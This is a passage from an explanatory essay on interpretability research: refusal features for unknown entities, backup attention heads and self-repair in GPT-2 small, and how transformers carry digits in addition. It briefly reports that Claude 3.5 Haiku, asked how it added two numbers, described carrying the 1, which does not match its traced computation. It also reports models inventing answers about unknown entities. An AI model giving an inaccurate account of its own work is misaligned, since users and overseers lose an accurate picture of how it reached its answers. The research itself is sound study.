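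They also traced an error the model made when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal. In the invented formula, k = 0.7 gives 4 − 4.2 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so partial recognition can switch the refusal off completely. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline. The model also declined when asked about a less well-known researcher.

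### Whether the models rely on these features

Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Steering this strong could cause refusals through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore restricted features to values that occur on real prompts. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one, and measured what fraction of the normal difference in behaviour this reproduced.

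Suppose a model refuses 20% of questions about known entities and 80% of questions about unknown ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. If copying the feature raises the refusal rate for known entities from 20% to 23%, it has transferred 3 of those 60 points, or 5%.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect in the smaller Gemma 2. But copying natural values of either the known-entity or the unknown-entity feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. They did find effects at natural values when they applied the same method to a separate direction that controls refusal of instructions, so the weak result isn't simply a failure of the test. The model may still represent familiarity in some other way, perhaps across many features. Che and Li also tried a direction computed from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it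 in had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma the pattern was reversed.

A model can also distinguish names without acting on the distinction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the same small Gemma chat model about invented entities such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier reading the residual stream perfectly separated these questions from questions about real entities. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. The direction that best separated the names was almost perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to the direction that produced refusals.

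In Llama 3.2 1B the two directions were also nearly perpendicular, but the model declined every question about an invented entity. So the angle between them doesn't determine whether a model declines. Llama must connect recognising the name to declining in some other way, which Galeone and colleagues didn't find.

### What fine-tuning contributed

The ability to recognise names emerges in the base model, before any chat training. Ferrando and colleagues found the features for it with autoencoders fitted to that model. The same features affected refusals in the chat model, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had reused an existing mechanism.

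Models decline to answer mostly because developers train them to. Google included examples in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data to encourage it to refuse rather than make up facts, and Anthropic trains Claude to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". That is reasonable for a model trained to continue text, since the next word in such a sentence is usually a sport. The "can't answer" default therefore depends on the chat format, which the model learned during fine-tuning to associate with declining.

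Galeone and colleagues measured part of this change in Gemma. In the base model, real entities lay further along a direction associated with cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" than invented ones did. Fine-tuning reversed the order, moving the gap from −23 to +50. The angle between that direction and the refusal direction stayed the same, but this is weak evidence about where the mechanism came from, because they built both directions from the unembedding matrix. The unchanged angle mainly shows that fine-tuning hardly changed that matrix.

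Further training can shift the default toward or away from abstaining. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that training a model of about 3 billion weights to abstain raised its rate of correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the supplied documents or its own knowledge. The original model scored about 76% on both measures with the same prompt template, so the prompt's wording accounted for much of the change. *SEAT* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts could make Llama 3 8B answer confidently where it had previously abstained.

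Fine-tuning has no comparable effect on attention heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it barely changed how active the heads were. Pretraining alone appears to produce the idle heads, although some recent models have gates or artificial sinks built into the architecture.

### Recognising a name or detecting a failure

Familiarity is a more useful warning sign than darkness was in the invented cat classifier, because it indicates whether the model is likely to know the answer. But it doesn't depend on an attempt to answer. The two Gemma features that Ferrando and colleagues steered are in layers 13 and 15, while the fact-retrieving heads they examined are in layers 18 and 20. Within a forward pass, the features are computed before those heads retrieve anything, so they can't be a response to failed retrieval and are, in effect, a prediction based on the name.

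The Karpathy case suggests that the refusal depends on a forecast of whether the model will know the answer, rather than on a failure to retrieve it. The name was familiar but the model didn't have the fact, and the refusal stayed off. A fallback that responded to failed retrieval would have come on. The problem seems to be common. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to decline questions when they would otherwise make something up. After training on questions about subjects it had few associations with, the model declined only 28% of the questions it would get wrong about subjects it did have associations with. Training directly on this harder kind of question raised the figure only to 33%.

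Some internal signals come closer to indicating failure. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. Using it to rank one right and one wrong answer would give the correct order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature also responds to phrases like "the cause remains under investigation". But the researchers excluded refusals from this analysis, so it can't show whether the feature causes the model to decline to answer.

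Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an order of events in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that looks more like a default followed by a correction. They studied ten chat models on questions with no available answer, such as one about a passage that lacks the necessary information. For each question, they subtracted the highest logit of any word that begins an abstention from the highest logit of any word that begins an answer, then calculated how much each head and feed-forward layer contributed to this margin.

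Even when the models ended up abstaining, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, and the margin fell sharply only after that. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, this late correction was too weak and the models favoured answering. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declining is the default, so the default may differ between models or between kinds of question.

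Removing the components that promote abstention changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, which fits a late correction. But removing the components that promote answering also changed more decisions towards answering (31.7%) than towards abstaining (3.4%). So one group doesn't simply set a default that the other opposes. The late components might be responding to the early layers' preference for answering, or they might just be slower to process the question. Changing the early preference while keeping the question the same would distinguish these possibilities.

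## Backup attention heads that take over when others are removed

Researchers know which attention heads in GPT-2 small supply the answer in one kind of sentence, so they can remove those heads without changing the input. When they do, other heads contribute more to the same answer, and the model still gets it right. These backup heads respond to the loss of another part of the network, whereas an idle head that becomes active on computer code is responding to the text.

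### Name movers and their backups

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts this name. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" has appeared twice and make later heads attend to it less. Three name-mover heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, then attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit.

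To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five strongest predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name to copy. The answer margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", fell by only 5%. Other heads were now supplying much of the answer, and the team called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

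In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on similar sentences, this time replacing the outputs with zeros. They also removed the backups.

| Heads removed | Answer margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | |
| Three name movers | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 1.27 | 1.30 |

A margin of 2.57 makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John", and 2.29 makes it about ten times as likely. The model still performs well with one group removed, but much less well with both removed. Removing either group lowers the margin by about the same amount, so the default group is identified instead by each head's direct contribution, which is how far its own output moves the margin when everything else stays fixed. In the intact model, the three name movers contribute 2.52 and the eight backups 0.57.

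### Doing more, or interfering less

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the answer's logit. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the replacement. They called this the Hydra effect.

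Later feed-forward layers also responded. They lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy functions. An early part computes x, which normally equals a signal u in the input. A later part adds f, so the output is x + f. With u = 3:

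| Later part | Output when intact (x = 3) | Output with the early part deleted (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Erasure: f = −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Deleting the early part leaves the output unchanged in both examples, so someone who measured only the change in output would count both as repair. But only the switch example has a part that becomes active because another is missing. In the erasure example, a part that was active in the intact model becomes inactive. Erasure in real models is partial, so it doesn't remove an answer completely.

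In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced a form of erasure in GPT-2 small to particular heads. After "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) attends to the first "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

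In the sentence about Mary and John, head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, lower the logit of "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. Deleting the name movers leaves these two heads with little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to this change. Unlike a fallback, these heads are active when the default works and quiet when it fails. Apart from any repair, their everyday use is to stop the model from repeating words it has just read.

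McDougall and colleagues compared the weights of the name mover heads and the backup heads. They found that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes the backups attend less to that name. Deleting the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backups attend to the name more and copy it more strongly.

A fallback needs this kind of internal sign, because it depends on what the default has produced. Its exact form is less clear. Removing the component of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" barely changed most backups, so the inhibition must depend largely on something else in that output.

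In measurements by Gong and colleagues, removing the name movers raised the eight backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the two suppressing heads, rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. About half of the repair by attention heads therefore came from outside the backup group.

### Repair as a side effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether repair also happens on ordinary text. They removed individual heads from models in several families and defined self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

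When any one of many heads in later layers was removed, the model partly made up for the loss, but the amount varied widely. It could make up for almost all of a head's contribution on one token and almost none on another. Sometimes the layers after the removed head overcorrected, and the prediction improved.

Some of this repair happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before the unembedding, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens this vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

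Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit of 15. Removing the head would lower the logit to 14.5. If the removal also shortens the residual stream vector by about 2%, the model scales up what remains by a factor of 1.02, and the logit becomes 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

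Erasure in the feed-forward layers has also been traced to individual neurons. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Deleting the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference looks like repair.

A few such neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, the most helpful neuron often offset at least a tenth of the removed head's direct contribution. The helpful neurons varied with the text. In a much smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so these neurons don't form a fixed repair module.

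Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. The rescaling convinced them that some repair is a by-product of how ablation disturbs the network. But the rescaling doesn't explain the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm scale at its normal value, removing the name movers still produced 81% of the original increase in the backups' importance.

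### Measuring each head twice

Finding a backup is difficult if it does nothing until another part fails. Suppose a model's answer signal is

signal = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the default works and 0 when it is gone, and b is the backup's activity, also 1. In the intact model the signal is 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Deleting the backup still gives 1, and small changes to b do nothing because the formula multiplies them by zero. A head with no connection to the task would look the same. With the default deleted, the signal equals b, so deleting the backup as well reduces it from 1 to 0.

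Gong and colleagues used an example like this to prove that no score can separate a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head if it uses only the head's activity, its gradient and the effect of deleting it from the intact model. Their alternative, conditional co-ablation, deletes each candidate head twice:

score = (effect of deleting it after the name movers) − (effect of deleting it from the intact model)

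They measure an effect as the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. They use variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. A head's score is the increase in its effect, so a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.4, while one whose effect stays at 0.5 scores zero, even if it is important.

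They ranked GPT-2 small's other 141 heads by this score and compared the ranking with the eight known backups. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best standard attribution method that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. The ranking also depended on which heads they removed first. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

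A further test gives the best evidence that the backups respond to the deletion of the name movers. With those heads deleted, the researchers froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The margin fell by another 0.57, so part of the repair depends on the backups changing their output.

However, the proof covers perfectly dormant backups, while GPT-2's are only approximately dormant, and two simple measures find them without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to "Mary" gives 0.96. Both require some prior knowledge of the circuit, but so does conditional co-ablation, which starts from a list of the default's heads.

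The 0.941 figure also makes the method look more decisive than it is. Only four of its eight top-ranked heads were known backups. When Gong and colleagues extended the test to other circuits, the score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Turning the default down gradually

Comparing an intact model with an ablated one gives only two points, which can't distinguish a sudden switch from a gradual change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the default in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict.

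Let a be a core neuron's normal activity on a statement, a′ its activity on the paired statement, and m the midpoint between them. The researchers set the neuron to

activity = m + λ × (a − a′)/2

The dose λ sets the neuron's activity. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, a. At λ = 0 its activity is the same for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer, a′. If a is 8 and a′ is 2, the activity is 5 + 3λ.

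Ordinary ablations are also doses, but the researcher doesn't choose their strength. In this example, setting the neuron to zero means 5 + 3λ = 0, so λ is about −1.7. This removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron beyond its normal value for a false statement. If the neuron's two values were 8 and 6 instead, zero would correspond to λ = −7.

For each later part of the network, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution E to the correct verdict at each dose. This is the amount by which the verdict margin falls when the part takes the value it has on the paired statement. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

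E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how its contribution changes with the core's signal. If γ is negative, the part contributes more to the correct verdict as the core's signal weakens.

The invented example below shows what the intermediate doses add. The first part is a switch that adds 2 once λ falls below −0.25, and the second follows a line with own = 1 and γ = −1.

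| Dose λ | One switch | Straight line | Average over four prompts with different switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both parts rise from 0 to 2 under a single ablation at λ = −1, but they respond differently at the doses in between. The last column shows how averages can mislead. Its switch turns on at λ = 0.75 on one prompt, 0.25 on another, −0.25 on a third and −0.75 on a fourth. Each response is abrupt, but their average is the same straight line.

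Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights, and positive for the other 16. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B reduces the margin on true statements by about 2.9 in the intact model. Its fitted line puts the reduction at 1.8 when the core carries no signal and 0.6 when the signal is reversed. The neuron opposes the verdict at all three signal levels, though by less as the core's signal weakens and reverses, rather than switching on at any of them.

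They then repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using the two name movers in layer 9 as the core and pairing sentences in which the two names were swapped. Seven of the ten heads that the core could reach followed a line with a negative slope: head 10.7, five backups and the third name mover. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

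### How far the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues' evidence also fits a line. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured the extra damage from deleting a backup at each stage. The damage rose by nearly the same amount each time, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These averages show no sign of a threshold, so the studies seem to agree that the response is gradual.

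In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues compared the name movers' output weights with the weights that determine where each later head attends. Heads whose weights aligned more closely with the name movers' tended to have steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.82 across ten heads). This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers affect later heads by changing their attention to names. The connection is always present in the weights, but the signal passing through it changes.

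What the papers dispute is how the backups behave while the name movers are working. "Dormant" understates their role, since their direct contribution in the intact model is about a fifth of the margin. But "opposition" describes the group poorly, because that contribution is positive. A negative slope can belong to a head that opposes the answer less when the default weakens or to one that supports it more. Head 10.7 is the first kind, and the backups as a group look more like the second. (The comparison is inexact, because Ahmad and colleagues' measure includes effects that pass through other parts, while the direct contribution doesn't.)

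A backup head can still be a fallback if its contribution grows linearly with the missing signal, because the weakening of the default heads is still what causes it to contribute more. But the backup heads aren't used only when needed, because they also contribute while the default heads are working.

The dose experiment shows that the response is smooth and roughly straight between λ = −1 and λ = 1, but not that it is exactly a line. Beyond full reversal, the responses level off. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. On the true-or-false task, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points predicted the new results considerably better. The fits also use averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, which could hide abrupt switches on individual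 prompts, as in the last column of the example.

Exchanging the names might also never activate a backup head that responds only to a missing name. At λ = 0, the two name movers write an even mixture of what they would write for "Mary" and for "John", and at λ = −1 they copy the wrong name. Neither case resembles a model in which no name mover has written anything.

Head 10.6 could be a case of this. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are removed. In the dose experiment, its response was flat or nearly flat. But that experiment changed only two of the three name movers and measured the contribution differently. When the reference values were set another way, all ten heads passed the test for a linear response. Running both measurements on the same prompts while shrinking the name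 movers' output towards zero would show whether the head has a threshold.

### Whether training contains failures like these

GPT-2 never loses three whole heads when it processes ordinary text, so it isn't obvious why training would prepare it for that. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause. If dropout sometimes disabled part of a name mover during training, a network would have a lower loss if other heads could also copy the name. Dropout is much milder than deleting three chosen heads, but it would still favor redundancy.

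Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, but it may have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. However, those models also use separate matrices for reading tokens in and predicting them, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so dropout may not explain the difference. Training the same architecture with and without dropout would isolate its effect.

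McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent may be another source of failures, because it could occasionally break a component while updating the weights. Redundancy would then be useful during training even if it has no use afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation that doesn't require heads to have failed during training. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer reduces the remaining error in the residual stream's estimate of the answer. Several heads can copy names. The first to do so would leave a signal in the residual stream that reduces copying by later heads. Removing the first head would remove that signal, so a later head would copy the name instead. Training on ordinary text would often reinforce this behavior, because an earlier head often does only part of a task.

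Some evidence supports this hypothesis. The backups sometimes move names on ordinary text even when no head has been removed. They also began moving names in the sentences about Mary and John when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, one head contributed less when they added its own output to its input in advance, as though its work had already been done. But induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't cover every task.

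A backup head that becomes active when another head's output is missing won't necessarily correct an output that is wrong. Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small fail on natural text by mentioning both names twice. In one example, they inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day between John and Mary's trip to the store and John's gift of milk. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary sentences. The backup heads evidently didn't correct those errors. They probably rely on the same earlier heads as the default heads do to identify which name to ignore, so an error in those earlier heads would affect both.

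Corrupting text is a more natural test than removing attention heads, because real inputs contain typing errors and missing words. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. One model still continued half of the sequences correctly when 40% of the positions were corrupted.

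Copying activations from clean runs into corrupted ones showed where the corruption mattered. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the clean positions had the larger effect. The same shift appeared in pretrained language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Garg and Beck describe this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. The recovery gives little support to the idea of a dedicated backup. In the small models, removing up to all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so recovery doesn't depend on any one layer's heads. A sequence that rises by two also repeats the same rule in many places, so the model may read the rule from the undamaged numbers without any part of the model detecting that other numbers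 are wrong.

A more direct test of the backup heads would use ordinary sentences on which the name mover heads copy the right name only weakly. If the backup heads contribute more on those sentences, and freezing them at their usual output makes the answers worse, they act as a fallback in normal use as well as when other heads are removed.

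## Addition: how transformers handle carried digits

A simple default for addition is to add the two digits in each column and keep the last digit of the result. This works for 231 + 124, but in 236 + 125 the units add up to 11, and the tens digit comes out one too low unless the network adds the carried 1. This failure happens on ordinary inputs, whereas the failure created by deleting attention heads never happens on ordinary text.

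In a cascade, a carry passes through columns whose own digits add to 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add to 10 or more and ten add to exactly 9. With random digits, the tens column produces a carry by itself 45% of the time and passes one on from the units 4.5% of the time. Each extra column makes a cascade ten times rarer. If gradient descent produces separate modules for hard cases, addition is a good place to look for them, because researchers can calculate exactly which sums are hard.

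### A part that adds the carried 1

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sums of three-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. All reached perfect accuracy. The first layer brings together the two digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, an attention head helps determine whether a column needs a carry, using information from the column to its right. The final feed-forward layer then adds the carried 1.

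Zeroing that feed-forward layer left 90% to 96% of the digits correct in sums without carries. In sums where the tens carried into the hundreds, only 14% of the hundreds digits were still correct, and the other 86% were off by exactly the 1 that should have been carried.

To find the neurons responsible, Kruthoff compared each neuron's activation on sums without carries with its activation on four kinds of sum with carries. He selected the neurons that were more active on any of the four, about 86 in one model. Without them, the model got every carry-free sum right and left out the carried 1 wherever one was needed. This is good evidence of a separable part that the network uses conditionally. The count of 86 is less reliable, because a neuron needed to pass only one of the four comparisons, and some may have passed without contributing to the carry.

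Without the attention head, the models still added every carry they should have, but they also added carries to sums that had none. In those sums, 48% of the hundreds digits and 69% of the tens digits were wrong in this way. The head therefore seems to matter on easy sums, where it helps prevent a carry. Kruthoff zeroed the head, however, so some of this damage may be spoofing.

### Learning carries after digits

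Kruthoff's one-layer models never reached perfect accuracy. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right, so it must account for carries before it reaches the columns that produce them. For a typical answer digit, one attention head reads that column, and two others read the next two columns to the right.

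Quirke and Barez plotted separate learning curves for columns that need only base addition, columns that receive a single carry, and cascades. The loss started at the same level for base addition and single carries, but fell sooner for base addition. The loss on cascades stayed erratic. The trained model could add 45 + 55, but it had a high loss on longer cascades such as 445 + 555. We would expect this order if training reduces the most common errors first and the remaining errors later.

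On questions that need only base addition, replacing the output of the head that reads the current column with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08, so the model hardly depends on those heads when there is no carry.

### Labelling a column as uncertain

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models to add, subtract or do both. Nearly all the models had two or more layers, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors per million questions. From the models' internals, they worked out an algorithm that handles cascades of carries of any length. It gives each column one of three labels: "carry" if its digits add up to 10 or more, "no carry" if they add up to 8 or less, and "uncertain" if they add up to 9. An uncertain column takes its label from the column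 to its right, and the units column is never uncertain because nothing can carry into it.

| Column in 555 + 448 | Total | Last digit | First label | Resolved label | Carry received | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 | uncertain | carry | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 | uncertain | carry | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3 | carry | carry | 0 | 3 |

To add 555 and 448, the model has to write the thousands digit first. The hundreds and tens each add up to 9, so each carries only if it receives a carry, and the two columns together don't determine the thousands digit. The units add up to 13, which makes the tens carry and then the hundreds. The thousands digit is therefore 1, and the answer is 1003. If the second number were 443, the units would add up to 8, neither the tens nor the hundreds would carry, and the answer would be 998.

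An automated search found every step of the algorithm in all 27 accurate models that could add. In a five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the others with their averages. Each component was an attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

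### Whether the carry waits for a failure

Quirke and colleagues found that the models compute each column's own carry straight away and combine the carries later, when they produce the answer. The rule for uncertain columns resembles a fallback, because it uses another column only when the first one doesn't determine the carry, but the models compute the other column's carry either way.

A network could also get the same results without checking the columns one at a time. To find out whether the hundreds receive a carry in 555 + 448, it could multiply the tens total by 10, add the units total, and check whether the result is at least 100. The result is 90 + 13 = 103, so there is a carry. For 555 + 443, it is 90 + 8 = 98, so there isn't. This calculation always uses both columns, but the units change the outcome only when the tens add up to 9. Quirke and colleagues found that the final combining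 step acts like a threshold, and some of their evidence from longer sums is consistent with a code that weights columns by place value. They did not establish that any one head selects the column that decides the carry.

One head in a five-digit model comes closer to a fallback. When the model writes the hundreds digit, this head recomputes the carry from the tens digits, although an earlier position has already computed a value that also takes the units into account. Activation patching suggested that the model relies on the earlier value only when the two disagree. The researchers think the model first learned the estimate from the tens digits, which was enough for about 90% accuracy, and later learned to use the value that includes the units.

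This is suggestive, but a network that uses the earlier value only when the two disagree would give the same results as one that always uses it. A sharper test would patch in an earlier value that contradicts a definite label. A fallback would keep the definite label, because nothing has marked that label as insufficient.

Ordinary sums can't show whether the carry mechanism responds to an incoming carry or to the default digit being wrong, because a column's default digit is wrong exactly when a carry arrives from the right. The two always occur together, unlike darkness and blur in the invented cat classifier, but interventions can separate them. When Quirke and colleagues switched only the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depends on it changed. The feed-forward layers that produce the answer seem to follow the carry signal, whether or not the default digit needed correcting.

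Models that both add and subtract compute even more results they may not need. Many components compute the digit for addition and the digits for subtraction at the same time, and later layers select one. In one model, changing the internal state that makes this selection turned a subtraction answer into the correct addition digit 96% of the time, so the addition result must have been largely available during subtraction.

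In these small models, the carry mechanism runs on every sum but changes the answer to only some. There is strong evidence for conditional use, but the only evidence for a fallback is that one head.

### What the enriched training data contributed

Quirke and colleagues saw that their early models failed on cascades, so they made 60% of the training data harder, partly by altering random digits so that more columns added up to 9. The longest cascades occur in only about 3 in 10,000 ordinary ten-digit sums.

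The enrichment can't be the whole explanation. Adding more cascades to the data sped up training but didn't lower the loss, and adding attention heads to a one-layer model didn't lower it either. The smallest model that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each. Kruthoff's models also learned to carry from an ordinary sample of three-digit sums, in which short cascades are fairly common. It therefore seems likely that carry machinery emerges without special data, but that reliable handling of long cascades depends a good deal on the researchers' choices.

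The format of the training text can matter too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication problems with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the position of each space to represent the carry into the next digit.

### Large models: parallel estimates

Large language models, which learn from sums scattered through ordinary text, seem to add differently from models trained only on addition. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

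Neither path has a separate step for carrying the 1. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose between them: 95 is 3 away from 92, and 85 is 7 away. The paths also run in parallel, so the exact one doesn't wait for the approximate one to fall short. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit and changed the last one. Suppressing the approximate features left the last-digit path intact. (Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1.)

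The feature that combines 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic questions. It helps the model predict the publication year of a journal volume from the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is a counterexample to the poor reuse that Csordás and colleagues found in smaller networks.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a larger collection of partial rules in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, which they called a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it supports 158 along with many wrong answers, but other neurons support different sets that also include 158. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the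 model's arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues then zeroed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums that fitted the rule, and by less on other sums. Which of these neurons the model uses therefore depends on the numbers in the question. More of the neurons applied on sums the model got wrong than on sums it got right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. There was no sign of a second method taking over when the rules gave weak support.

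The rules also grew steadily during Pythia's training and were already the main method at the earliest checkpoint tested, so they didn't replace an earlier default method. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 follow-up, found that a small shared set of late-layer neurons does arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, words or code. Performance fell quickly when those neurons were removed, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

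*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives a rival account of how models combine the pieces. It proposes that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a dial with 100 positions, turning 36 places and then 59 more ends at 95, again without a separate carry.

### Carries that large models miss

Some large models seem to process columns separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely distinct groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773, intending to change only the last digit and get 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, such swaps produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Their main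 experiments avoided carries, so these figures show that the columns are partly separable when no digit is carried between them.

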